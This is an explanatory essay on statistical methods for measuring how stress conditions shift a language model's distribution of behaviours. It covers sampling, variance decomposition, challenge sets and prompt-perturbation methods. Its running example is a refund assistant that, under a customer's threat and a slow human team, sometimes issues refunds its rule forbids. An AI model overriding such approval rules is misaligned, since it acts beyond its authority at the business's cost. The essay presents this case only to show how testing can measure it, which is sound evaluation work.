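# Measuring How Stress Shifts the Distribution of Language Model Behaviour

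## Language models as sources of varying behaviour

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies use these models to build chatbots, coding tools and customer-service assistants, all of which can respond differently to the same request. A tester therefore learns little about a model from running a test once. The tester has to measure how often the model shows each possible behaviour, and whether those frequencies change when the task gets harder. Researchers who measure such changes have taken their methods from psychological testing, survey statistics and the checks that banks run on their financial models.

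Suppose an online shop uses a model to answer refund requests. Refunds requested more than 30 days after delivery need an employee's approval, and a customer asks for one on day 45. The model can follow the rule and decline, ask an employee to decide, or break the rule and issue the refund. Over enough runs of the same request, it may well do all three, each in some proportion of the runs.

### How a model produces a response

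A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Separate software called the decoder then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

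In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through a toy example of a refund assistant with only four possible next tokens, each standing for an action: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) and deny the request (−1.0). Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. This gives the look-up a probability of 12.18/19.13, or 0.637, and the other three 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The decoder in effect lays these probabilities end to end, in that order, along a line from 0 to 1 and draws a pseudo-random number. Any number below 0.637 selects the look-up, while 0.90 selects asking for clarification.

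Temperature is a number T that divides every score before softmax, so that the probability of token i becomes

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where z_i is the token's score. Hydari and Iqbal's four scores give these probabilities at three temperatures:

| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
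| Ask for clarification | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The four always stay in the same order, but their proportions change. The lowest-ranked, denying the request, changes most, rising from roughly 1 draw in 1,000 to 8 in 100. Some decoders also discard the least likely tokens before drawing, which makes certain outcomes impossible at that step.

A single draw can matter a good deal, because each token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next scores. In an assistant that uses software tools, a few different tokens can turn an order look-up into an escalation. The tool then returns different information, which changes the rest of the run.

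At temperature 0 the decoder always takes the most probable token, but responses can still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports 80 distinct texts from 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on a large Qwen model at temperature 0. All 1,000 texts matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The differences arose because the server processes many users' requests together in batches. Batch size varies with traffic and affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, which changes how it rounds them. If two tokens are nearly tied for most probable, rounding can swap them. When the company's engineers made the order of addition independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports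 that such numerical fluctuations can reorder tokens, especially those of intermediate probability, whereas temperature only sharpens or flattens the distribution.

Testers cannot always set the temperature to 0. According to the programming site Real Python, Anthropic's interface rejects every value except 1.0 for models newer than Claude Opus 4.6. Testers therefore cannot turn off random sampling in those models and have to average over repeated runs.

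### From texts to behaviour scores

The probabilities of all possible responses form a distribution over texts, which is too large to list. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 texts of just 20 tokens. A hundred replies to the late customer might well be a hundred different texts, in which case we would learn nothing about refunds by counting how often each text occurs.

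Scoring the responses avoids this problem. A *behaviour score* is a label or number that a tester gives to one model response, such as "broke the rule" or a toxicity score. The *behaviour distribution* is how often each score occurs when the model runs many times under stated conditions. To estimate it, the tester divides the number of runs with each score by the total number of runs. If 100 runs of the refund request produce 88 refusals to pay, 10 referrals to a human and 2 payments, the estimates are 0.88, 0.10 and 0.02. With only these three proportions to estimate, 100 runs are enough to estimate each to within about seven percentage points. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) describes this procedure in the terms of bank risk modelling. Each response is one realisation of a random variable, and each run starts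 in a fresh session so that nothing carries over from the last.

The 1,000 responses in the Feynman experiment contain 80 distinct texts. A score that records only the city of birth counts them all as one behaviour, because Queens is part of New York City.

The tester has to decide what counts as the same behaviour, which can be awkward. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models and found no shared way of measuring how much texts differ. One researcher described stories with many different plots that were all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and wondered whether they were similar, which depends on whether the tester cares about plots or names.

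Garcia-Lorite and Merino found a case where the result depended on the scoring rule. They asked a Google model to classify a borrower with an income of €60,000 and debt payments of €24,000 a year, a ratio of 40%. The prompt defined 30% to 50% as medium risk. They tried five wordings of the question at three temperatures, with 100 runs each. Under a wording that asked for the classification before the explanation, the model sometimes opened with "High risk", worked through the arithmetic and then corrected its answer to medium. Those responses count as errors if only the opening line is scored, but every run under that wording was correct if the whole response is scored. Neither rule is wrong in general, though a bank whose software reads only the first line should score only that line. For the refund assistant, the natural thing to score is whether it paid, regardless of what it wrote around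 the payment.

### Three sources of variation

Scores can differ between runs because of the random draw, the test item or the condition. The random draw includes the decoder's sampling and the server's rounding effects. A test item is the particular case given to the model, here one customer with one order and one complaint. The condition is everything else about the set-up, including the wording of the instructions, the available tools, the state of the order database and the temperature.

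A *stress condition* is a specified change to the prompt, environment or decoding that makes the task harder or adds drawbacks to the wanted behaviour. For the refund assistant, it might be a customer's threat to complain publicly, combined with a notice that the human team will take six hours to reply. Stress in this sense does not imply an emotional state in the model. It also differs from server load testing, in which engineers flood a service with requests to see when it slows or fails. A tester can apply one stress condition or draw many at random from a wider set.

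Papers divide the variation differently. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses "prediction noise" for variation between answers to the same question and "data noise" for variation due to the choice of questions. Wang also counts prompt formatting as a source of prediction noise. Treating formatting as noise is reasonable for ranking models, but a stress test has to keep the stress condition separate because it measures that condition's effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, distinguishes variation due to items, repeated runs, and prompt or scoring choices, and states that its error bars cover only the items.

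How much each source contributes depends heavily on the task and on the score. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, running each of 10 prompts 100 times on each model. They scored the same responses for the originality and the number of ideas. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in originality, and repeated runs of one model on one prompt accounted for 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for 4% and repeated runs for 34%. Differences between models accounted for most of the rest.

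*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, differences between items made up about 80% of the variance and prompt wording only 2.7%. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. These percentages are not comparable with Haase's, because Messing divides up the uncertainty in an average score, while Haase and colleagues divide up the spread of single responses. The 2.7% is also not evidence that stress would have little effect, because Messing deliberately used wordings that kept the task, answer format and scoring fixed, and a stress condition could change the prompt more. Even ordinary formatting choices can explain most of the variance in a weak model. In *Measured or Real?* (2026), the number of worked examples in the prompt explained 73% of the variance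 for the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B.

A tester can easily mistake one source of variation for another. If the tester runs the refund request once without stress and once with it, and the stress has no effect, both runs come from the distribution 0.88, 0.10, 0.02. The two scores agree with probability 0.88² + 0.10² + 0.02² = 0.785, so in more than a fifth of such tests the tester would see a change in behaviour caused only by random sampling. Changing the customer as well would add another possible cause. The remedy is to run the same items many times each, both with and without the stress. Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, prediction noise is typically larger than data noise, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other and much of that variation cancels. Similar cancellation should help when comparing a model with itself, unless the stress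 affects some items and not others.

### What benchmark accuracy averages over

A benchmark is a fixed collection of test items with a scoring rule, and accuracy is the share of responses that the rule counts as correct. Accuracy averages over the items and, if the tester repeats them, over the random draws. Testers usually hold the condition fixed.

*New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, introduces a publication on evaluation statistics. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. It also gives an example of how similar averages can hide different patterns of variation. A group of models scored roughly 83% on each of two tasks, one about reading small tables and the other about spotting invalid logical arguments. Their performance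 varied less between attempts at the same question on the table task than on the logic task, but more from question to question.

In an exaggerated version, one model always gets the same 83 of 100 questions right and the other 17 wrong, while another model gets each question right on 83% of attempts. Both have an accuracy of 83%, and for both the variance of a single right-or-wrong score is 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.141. Wang splits this total into the variance of the questions' average scores and the average variance between attempts at one question. The first model's variance comes entirely from differences between questions, and the second's comes entirely from differences between attempts. An operator could avoid the first model's errors by not giving it the 17 questions it fails, but this wouldn't work for the second model, which can fail on any question.

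Accuracy also merges all the ways of being wrong, and for stress testing this can be the costlier loss. Here are the refund counts from before, beside 100 runs of the same request under the threat of a complaint and the six-hour wait for a human:

| | Follows the rule | Asks a human | Breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 unstressed runs | 88 | 10 | 2 |
| 100 stressed runs | 88 | 2 | 10 |

If only "follows the rule" counts as correct, accuracy is 88% in both rows, even though refunds against the rule rise fivefold. If these rates held over 10,000 such requests a month, the shop would make 1,000 of these refunds a month instead of 200.

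A different answer key would have shown the change. Counting a referral to a human as acceptable, which the shop's own rule allows, gives 98% without stress and 90% with it. But a tester who picks the key in advance has to guess which outcomes will replace which under stress, and keeping all three scores avoids that guess. The counts give only net changes, so they don't establish that eight runs that would have gone to a human ended in a payment instead. Some refusals may have become payments while an equal number of referrals became refusals. A distance measure is needed to quantify how far apart the two rows are, and a significance test to assess whether chance alone could explain the difference.

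## Fixed challenge sets and what they leave out

A tester who wants to know how stress changes a model's behaviour needs hard cases. Researchers have usually run every model on the same *challenge set*, a fixed list of test items built to expose a particular weakness. The best-known challenge sets date from 2017 to 2020, when language models were far smaller and researchers usually trained each one for a single task. Their scores are out of date, but testers still use their designs.

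### Four designs

One early set, from Jia and Liang (2017), *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tests reading comprehension by adding an irrelevant sentence to the end of a paragraph. In one example, a paragraph about Super Bowl 50 mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. The added sentence is about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". A model that had answered "John Elway" then answered "Jeff Dean". Across 16 models, such sentences cut the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the right answer on a scale of 0 to 100, from 75.4 to 36.4.

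*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tests for suspected shortcuts in models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", but a model that only checks for shared words will answer that it does. The team wrote 30 sentence templates, half of which make shortcuts like this fail, and generated 1,000 items from each to build a set called HANS. Four models that did well on the ordinary test mostly scored below 10% on items where the shortcuts fail, although guessing would give 50%.

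A contrast set is a set of small edits to an ordinary test item, most of which change the right answer. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) took a true caption about two chow dogs standing face to face and made it false by changing "two" to "three" or the dogs to cats. A model passes only if it gets every version right. Across ten datasets, models scored up to 25% lower on the edited items than on the originals.

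*Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes the three types of test in CheckList, a method for writing challenge sets. A minimum functionality test is a collection of simple examples of one ability. An invariance test applies a *meaning-preserving perturbation*, a change to the input that should leave the right answer unchanged, such as a paraphrase. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the answer in a known way. For the refund assistant, an invariance test could change the customer's name, and a directional test could move the request from day 45 to day 20, inside the 30-day limit. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave the method to a team that had already tested its commercial sentiment model extensively, and the team found new bugs.

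### Stratified, shifted and contrastive tests

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, point out that one training procedure can produce many models that score equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. They call such a procedure underspecified. To address this, they state in advance how the model should behave and then run three kinds of stress test that could prove the statement false.

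| Kind of test | What the tester compares | Example from their experiments | Refund example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified | Groups within an ordinary test set | Photos of skin conditions, grouped by skin type | Late requests, grouped by order value |
| Shifted | Average performance on ordinary and altered data | Eye images from a type of camera absent from training | Requests with and without typing errors |
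| Contrastive | Matched versions of one item | "A doctor is walking" beside the same sentence about a man or a woman | One request with and without a threat to complain |

Averaging F1 scores over the Super Bowl questions and similar ones is a shifted test, while contrast sets and invariance tests are contrastive. A shifted test reports averages, which stay the same if stress turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right. Only a contrastive test reveals those 20 changes. Any stress test of a model that samples its responses requires running each version of the input many times.

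### The case against relying on fixed sets

The argument against fixed sets has five premises, and few sets are open to all of them.

A fixed list covers only one selection of conditions. In HANS, the model BERT got 39% of items right when the first sentence joined two people with "and", and 0% when the second sentence swapped subject and object. Both kinds of item test the same shortcut, but a set containing only the first kind would have led to a quite different conclusion about BERT than a set containing only the second. Generating another 1,000 items from each template would not have helped. For the same reason, a good score is weak evidence that a model has no fault. Gardner and colleagues accept that contrast sets have only negative predictive power, meaning that they can reveal a fault but cannot confirm that a model has none.

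Researchers often choose items because an earlier model failed them. One of Jia and Liang's methods searches for ten words that most lower a particular model's score when added to the paragraph. The four models they attacked this way scored between 2.7 and 11.7 on the items built against them. Each scored 20 to 58 points higher on items built against one of the other three. When they added grammatical sentences instead, the gap was only 3 to 6 points, so its size depends on how intensive the search is.

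Picking the worst result from several attempts can make added text look harmful even when it has little effect. Jia and Liang's main method tries up to five sentences and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. When people were scored the same way, their score fell from 92.6 to 79.5, but with one sentence picked at random it fell only to 89.2. Most of the larger fall came from ordinary mistakes, which are more likely to occur in five attempts than in one. If the refund assistant breaks the rule in 2% of runs under every wording, the chance of at least one violation in five runs is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. A tester who kept the wordings that produced violations would be collecting wordings that are no more likely to cause a violation than any others.

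Many sets are also too small to detect modest differences. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) say in *Dynabench* that challenge sets often lack statistical power, the probability of detecting a difference that really exists, but they give no figures. Suppose stress lowers accuracy from 88% to 83%. A tester who uses separate items for the two conditions needs about 770 items in each to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the usual 5% significance level. Dividing a set into groups makes the problem worse. D'Amour and colleagues had thousands of skin photos but only 109 for one skin type, which they considered too few for reliable conclusions.

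Published items can leak into training data, and developers can train on them deliberately. Jia and Liang retrained a model on paragraphs with distracting sentences, and its score on their test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the distracting sentence from the end of the paragraph to the beginning and used different false answers, the retrained model scored 39.2 and the original model scored 34.3. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph and the false answers it had seen in training.

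Training on a challenge set can make a model worse at other things. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, trained RoBERTa on 500 statements about tables in which they had altered the numbers. Its accuracy rose from 67.2% to 85.4% on new items of this kind but fell from 72.7% to 62.1% on the ordinary test. Both teams deliberately trained on the items, so neither result shows how often items leak by accident or how much a leak would help a much larger model.

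Finally, most sets score only correctness. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT that differed only in their random starting points, and had them rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 did about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. But the versions differed in how they associated occupations with men or women. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Scoring only correctness would have missed this difference, just as the 88% accuracy did not show the fivefold rise in improper refunds. A tester can meet this objection and still use a fixed set by recording more about each response, since D'Amour and colleagues found the differences with a fixed set of sentences.

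### What fixed sets do well

Giving two models the same items allows exact comparison over time, because a difference between their scores cannot come from a difference in the items. It also cancels some of the noise, which partly answers the complaint about size. The fixed selection of conditions is not a drawback if the conclusion is only about those conditions. But leakage undermines the comparison, since a model from 2026 may have trained on a set from 2019. Choosing items that an earlier model failed also undermines it, because a later model can score higher simply by having different weaknesses.

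Fixed sets can also isolate a known weakness, as HANS does. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that made every sentence plausible, and used only verbs that were common in the training data. They also found a likely cause of the word-overlap shortcut: the training data contained 2,158 examples that supported it and only 261 that contradicted it. A tester can show that a model relies on a shortcut without a large or representative sample of language. A model that guessed at random would get 20 yes-or-no items in a row wrong only about once in a million attempts. HANS also largely avoids the objection about picking a particular model's failures, because it was built from a hypothesis about shortcuts.

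Gardner and colleagues estimate that, for many datasets, about a person-week of work produces some 1,000 items, so a team can enlarge a small fixed set or replace a leaked one with little work. But the people who write the new items still choose the conditions. None of these replies justifies treating the score as an estimate of how often a model will fail in use.

### Collecting new items against current models

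Dynabench is a web platform for replacing test items as models improve. An annotator writes an item meant to fool a current model and immediately sees whether it worked. Other people check that the intended answer is right. Developers can then train better models on the collected items, and annotators try to fool those models in the next round. One of the platform's tasks developed from ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that researchers collected in three such rounds. Models that scored above 90% on older tests of the same skill scored no higher than 50% on the second and third rounds.

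Collecting new items that fool an existing model avoids contamination for a while, because the items cannot have leaked into that model's training. It makes the selection problem worse, because an item now succeeds only if it fools that particular model. Kiela and colleagues accept this because they consider the worst case more interesting than the average one. For the fourth round of ANLI, they used two models with different designs so that the items would depend less on the quirks of one model.

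The method also takes more annotator effort as models become harder to fool. In the later rounds of ANLI, annotators fooled the model in fewer than one in ten attempts, so collecting 1,000 successful items would take more than 10,000 attempts. Scores from different rounds are hard to compare because the items and the target model change, and sometimes the source texts do too. Once a round closes, its items become another fixed challenge set that developers can train on.

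### Generating new items from templates

A template with blanks can produce fresh items with little effort. GSM-Symbolic, an early example for language models, varied problems from GSM8K, a well-known set of school arithmetic questions, to check whether high scores reflected stable reasoning. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) automated turning problems into templates. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. A language model writes the total as a + a/d, with a = 48 and d = 2, and a program checks that this formula gives the known answer, 72. The language model then proposes new values, such as a = 30 and d = 5, and lists the words to change. The program edits the text and computes the new answer, 36.

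The team started from problems that the model GPT-OSS had answered correctly, and tested three models on the altered versions:

| Source of problems | Altered problems kept | GPT-OSS | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemma4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 732 of 1,885 | 87.8% | 80.6% | 74.2% |
| MAWPS | 1,597 of 1,700 | 98.8% | 96.6% | 98.2% |
| MultiArith | 570 of 593 | 100% | 98.2% | 98.4% |

Barker and colleagues count the whole shortfall from 100% as a drop, which for Gemma4 on GSM8K is 25.8 points. This overstates the effect of the new numbers, because only GPT-OSS was certain to have solved all the original problems. Gemma4 solved 1,627 of the 2,000 originals in the full test, so it can have solved at most 86% of the 1,885 that GPT-OSS solved. If the 732 problems are typical of those 1,885, Gemma4's real drop is at most 12 points, and by the same reasoning DeepSeek-R1's is at most about 7 instead of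 19.4. GPT-OSS's drop of 12.2 points is more reliable, but it may include problems the model would have missed on a second attempt with the original numbers. Running all three models several times on both versions of the 732 problems would show how much of each drop the new numbers cause.

Templates are a good defence against leakage. A tester can publish some items, keep others from the same template private, and look for a gap between later models' scores on the two groups. But the fresh items come only from the template's own distribution. However many versions of Natalia's problem the program generates, each one adds a number to a fraction of itself. Similarly, a refund template could vary the customer, the product and the number of days, but it would never produce a failed database look-up unless someone had written one into it. Templates also exclude problems that are hard to rewrite.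 Barker and colleagues had to discard 61% of the GSM8K problems, probably because longer and more varied wording makes consistent edits difficult.

### Changing the weights of the items

Averaging over a set gives every item equal weight, and the choice of weights can change which model looks better. Suppose half the items in a refund set are ordinary late requests and the other half are late requests that include a threat to complain. Model A breaks the refund rule on 2% of ordinary requests and 20% of threatening ones, while model B breaks it on 5% and 10%. On this set B looks better, with an average violation rate of 7.5% against A's 11%. If only one real request in 20 includes a threat, A is better in practice, with a rate of 2.9% against B's 5.25%.

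In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) took four benchmarks and grouped the items on which models tended to succeed or fail together. Reweighting the items within these groups moved some models by as many as five places in the rankings. Across 100,000 random sets of weights, scores varied by up to 10% on three benchmarks and up to 3% on the fourth, a news summarisation task. The top two models swapped places in about half the sets on ANLI, but almost never on the summarisation task.

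The changes in rank after grouping are better evidence that a benchmark's composition matters than the results with random weights. For a model with accuracy p on n items, weights drawn this way give the score a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/(n + 1)), which is about 1.3 points for 70% accuracy on ANLI's 1,200 items. A fresh sample of 1,200 similar questions would cause about as much variation. With that standard deviation, the highest and lowest of 100,000 scores would differ by roughly ten points. The top two models on ANLI were also effectively tied.

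Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure called Harmony for judging whether a benchmark's average represents its parts. They divide the benchmark into k clusters of items that a model treats similarly, and compute

H = −(1/log k) Σ p_i log p_i, with p_i proportional to w_i exp(−((a_i − μ)/b)²).

In this formula, w_i is cluster i's share of the items, a_i is the model's accuracy on that cluster, μ is the overall accuracy, and b is a scale that depends on the spread of the accuracies, with a minimum of 0.02. The p_i add up to 1. Three clusters of equal size with 80% accuracy each give H = 1. If the accuracies are 90%, 90% and 60%, the average is still 80%, but the third cluster's p_i is almost zero and H falls to 0.63.

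The team computed Harmony for 19 benchmarks and 36 models, then removed items that closely resembled others. Accuracy shifted substantially on PubMedQA, a medical question set with low Harmony, and stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. But the team removed more items from benchmarks with low Harmony, which may explain some of the difference.

A low H can also be a false alarm. If three clusters contain 80%, 10% and 10% of the items and have identical accuracies, H is 0.58, lower than in the case with a real weakness, even though the average equals the accuracy on every cluster. Balancing the clusters also doesn't make a score match actual use, since a hospital or a shop is unlikely to get every kind of question equally often.

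## Treating stress conditions as random variables

A tester can treat stress conditions as random variables by stating how often each condition should occur and then drawing conditions at random with those probabilities, which together form the *stress distribution*. The average score then estimates the model's average behaviour over that distribution, and the tester can calculate its likely error. If the mix of conditions instead depends on which items the test's writers happened to include, the tester cannot say what the average score represents.

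### The two-stage model

In each run, the tester first draws a stress condition S at random from the stress distribution. S might be a threat to complain, a six-hour wait for a human or a failed order look-up. The model then samples a response under that condition. Let Y be 1 if the refund assistant breaks the rule and 0 if it does not, and let p(S) be the probability that Y = 1 under condition S. The overall violation rate μ is the average of p(S) over the stress distribution.

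A single score Y differs from μ partly because of the run and partly because of the condition:

Y − μ = (Y − p(S)) + (p(S) − μ).

Squaring this and averaging over both draws gives the variance of Y. The product of the two brackets averages to zero, because under any one condition Y equals p(S) on average. What remains is the law of total variance,

Var(Y) = E[p(S)(1 − p(S))] + Var(p(S)),

where E means the average over the stress distribution. E[p(S)(1 − p(S))] is the variance within conditions, and Var(p(S)) is the variance between them. If the tester draws k conditions independently and runs each one m times, the variance of the average score is

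Var(p(S))/k + E[p(S)(1 − p(S))]/(km).

Extra runs of the same conditions raise m, which shrinks only the within-condition part.

### Dividing a budget of 200 runs

Suppose the assistant breaks the rule in 10% of runs on average, and its violation rate has a standard deviation of 10 points across conditions. A yes-or-no score with a mean of 0.1 has a total variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The variance between conditions is 0.1² = 0.01, which leaves 0.08 within them. The standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true 10%, depends heavily on how the tester divides the runs:

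| Conditions | Runs of each | Variance from conditions | Variance from runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 10.2 points |
| 2 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.0004 | 7.3 points |
| 20 | 10 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 | 3.0 points |
| 200 | 1 | 0.00005 | 0.0004 | 2.1 points |

With two conditions, even a million runs of each would leave a standard error of 7.1 points. Repeating one prompt therefore cannot replace sampling more conditions.

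A tester who treats all 200 runs as independent will report 2.1 points in every row, which is 3.5 times too small for two conditions. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured this error on real data from 16 models, which attempted 99 recent programming problems five times each under each of two prompts. The problems correspond to stress conditions here. For conclusions about new problems, pooling the five runs gave confidence intervals about half as wide as they should have been. For conclusions about those 99 problems alone, the pooled intervals were about twice as wide as necessary, because the choice of problems no longer added any uncertainty. Likewise, a tester who cares about only one stress condition should run that one many times.

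Adding test items does not make up for testing under only one condition either. Messing used language models to judge pairs of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. With one judge and one judging prompt, the 95% intervals were reasonable for 100 pairs, but for 2,000 pairs they contained the average over all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result of that one set-up. Messing also reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a leaderboard of 17 models tested on computer tasks. The published intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Once Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software that connects the model to its tools, the intervals separated none.

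One run per condition gives the smallest error in the table, but it has drawbacks. Each condition's observed rate is then either 0% or 100%, so the tester can't separate the two kinds of variance or tell which conditions are dangerous. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs per problem were enough to estimate the split. New conditions also cost money to write and check. Their formula for the best number of runs per condition is

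R* = √((variance within / variance between) × (cost of a condition / cost of a run)).

In the refund example the variance ratio is 8, so if a new condition takes as many resources as 50 runs, the tester should run each condition 20 times. On the programming problems the ratio was only about 0.28, so the tester should run each condition about 4 times under the same assumption. Models either passed all five runs or failed all five on roughly 80% of those problems, which left little variation between runs to average out. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's interval by only 14% compared with single runs. The temperature was 0.3 for most models, and a higher one would probably have made repetition more useful.

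A tester comparing two models should draw the conditions once and use them for both, because part of the variation then cancels out of the difference. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares models' harmful responses on the same 200 prompts, with eight responses per prompt from each model. An analyst who computes confidence intervals by resampling has to resample whole prompts, keeping all the models' responses to each prompt together, to preserve this benefit.

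### ReliableEval

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) turned this reasoning into an evaluation method based on meaning-preserving perturbations in *ReliableEval*. Each perturbation sets the form of a whole benchmark, including the wording of the instructions and the order of the answer options. A model's score under a randomly drawn perturbation is a random variable, which they describe by two moments, its mean and variance over all perturbations.

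Nobody can run every perturbation, so the team defines when a sample is large enough. A sample of n perturbations gives a reliable evaluation if, for the mean and for the variance,

P(|value in the sample − value over all perturbations| > ε) < δ.

The recipe has four steps:

1. Choose the error margin ε and the failure probability δ. The team recommends 0.01 and 0.1, so that the estimate is within one point at least 90% of the time, because new models often beat old ones by only a few points.
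2. Define the perturbations. For multiple-choice questions, the team varied the wording of the instructions, the order of the options, their labels (letters, numbers or Roman numerals) and the separators between them.
3. Run a reference model on a large number of perturbations, here 100, and treat its mean and variance over these as the true values. For each n from 1 to 100, draw many subsets of n perturbations and record how far their moments fall from those values. The required sample size n* is the smallest n at which the 95th percentile of these errors is no larger than ε.
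4. Draw n* perturbations at random, run every model on all of them, and report the distribution of scores.

The team tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok-3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, with Llama as the reference. They used 5,700 MMLU questions, the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The standard deviation across perturbations ranged from under 1 point to about 7, depending on the model and benchmark. The models' scores often overlapped, so someone could pick a perturbation to support a preferred ranking. The number of perturbations needed also varied by model and benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B needed at least as many as Llama 3.3 70B, which suggests that researchers can use a smaller, cheaper model to choose a cautious sample size for a larger one in the same family.

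These results support drawing many prompts, but the recommended settings guarantee less than they seem to. A margin of 0.01 is too wide to be useful for the variance. The largest variance the team reports is 0.0051, so even an estimate of zero would fall within the margin.

The search can also stop too early. On GPQA-Diamond the standard deviations ranged from 1.7 to 7.1 points. By the usual normal approximation, estimating the mean to within one point 90% of the time takes about 8 perturbations for the steadiest model and about 138 for the least steady. A search over 100 perturbations can't return 138, and would stop at about 67 even with the least steady model as the reference. A subset of 67 contains two-thirds of the perturbations used to compute the "true" value, so its mean can't differ much from that value.

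On SimpleQA, the team also drew a new set of 1,000 questions from about 4,000 for each perturbation. This sampling alone would produce a variance of roughly 0.00015 to 0.0002. Four of the five models had variances between 0.0001 and 0.0003, which is weak evidence that wording matters. The fifth model's variance, 0.0049, is far too large to be explained by the sampling alone.

### PromptEval and FormatSpread

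ReliableEval requires a complete run of the benchmark for every perturbation. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, had already found a cheaper way to estimate how scores vary over a given pool of prompt templates. Their method, PromptEval, starts from a table with one row per template and one column per question. The tester runs a small share of the cells, spread evenly over rows and columns, and predicts the rest from

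P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − β_j))),

where θ_i measures how well template i works and β_j how hard question j is. This is the Rasch model from educational testing, with templates in place of pupils. A template with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of success on a question with β = 0 and a 27% chance on one with β = 2. The average of each completed row is that template's score, and the sorted scores give the distribution. Its median describes typical performance, while the 5th percentile describes what a user with no skill at writing prompts might get.

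Simple averages perform badly with so few runs. If 200 runs cover 100 templates, each template gets two answers, so its observed accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. PromptEval estimated medians well from 200 runs in most cases, though extreme percentiles needed more. For 100 templates on MMLU, it estimated percentiles accurately with only as many runs as two ordinary evaluations. More elaborate versions also use features of a template's text to predict θ.

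The team then measured 15 open models on MMLU. The choice of template made relatively little difference to scores averaged over all 57 subjects, which fits the small effect that Messing found. But within a single subject, the best and worst templates typically differed by about 10 points. The formula assumes that a template that helps on one question helps on all of them, so it cannot represent one that helps with easy questions and hurts with hard ones. The formula also doesn't help the tester choose the pool, a problem the team leaves open.

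Much of this work responds to *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which uses a grammar to generate equivalent prompt formats that differ in capitalisation, spacing, separators and option numbering. On one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Across 53 tasks with ten random formats each, the median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points. The largest gap for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the result reversed by at least two points in another.

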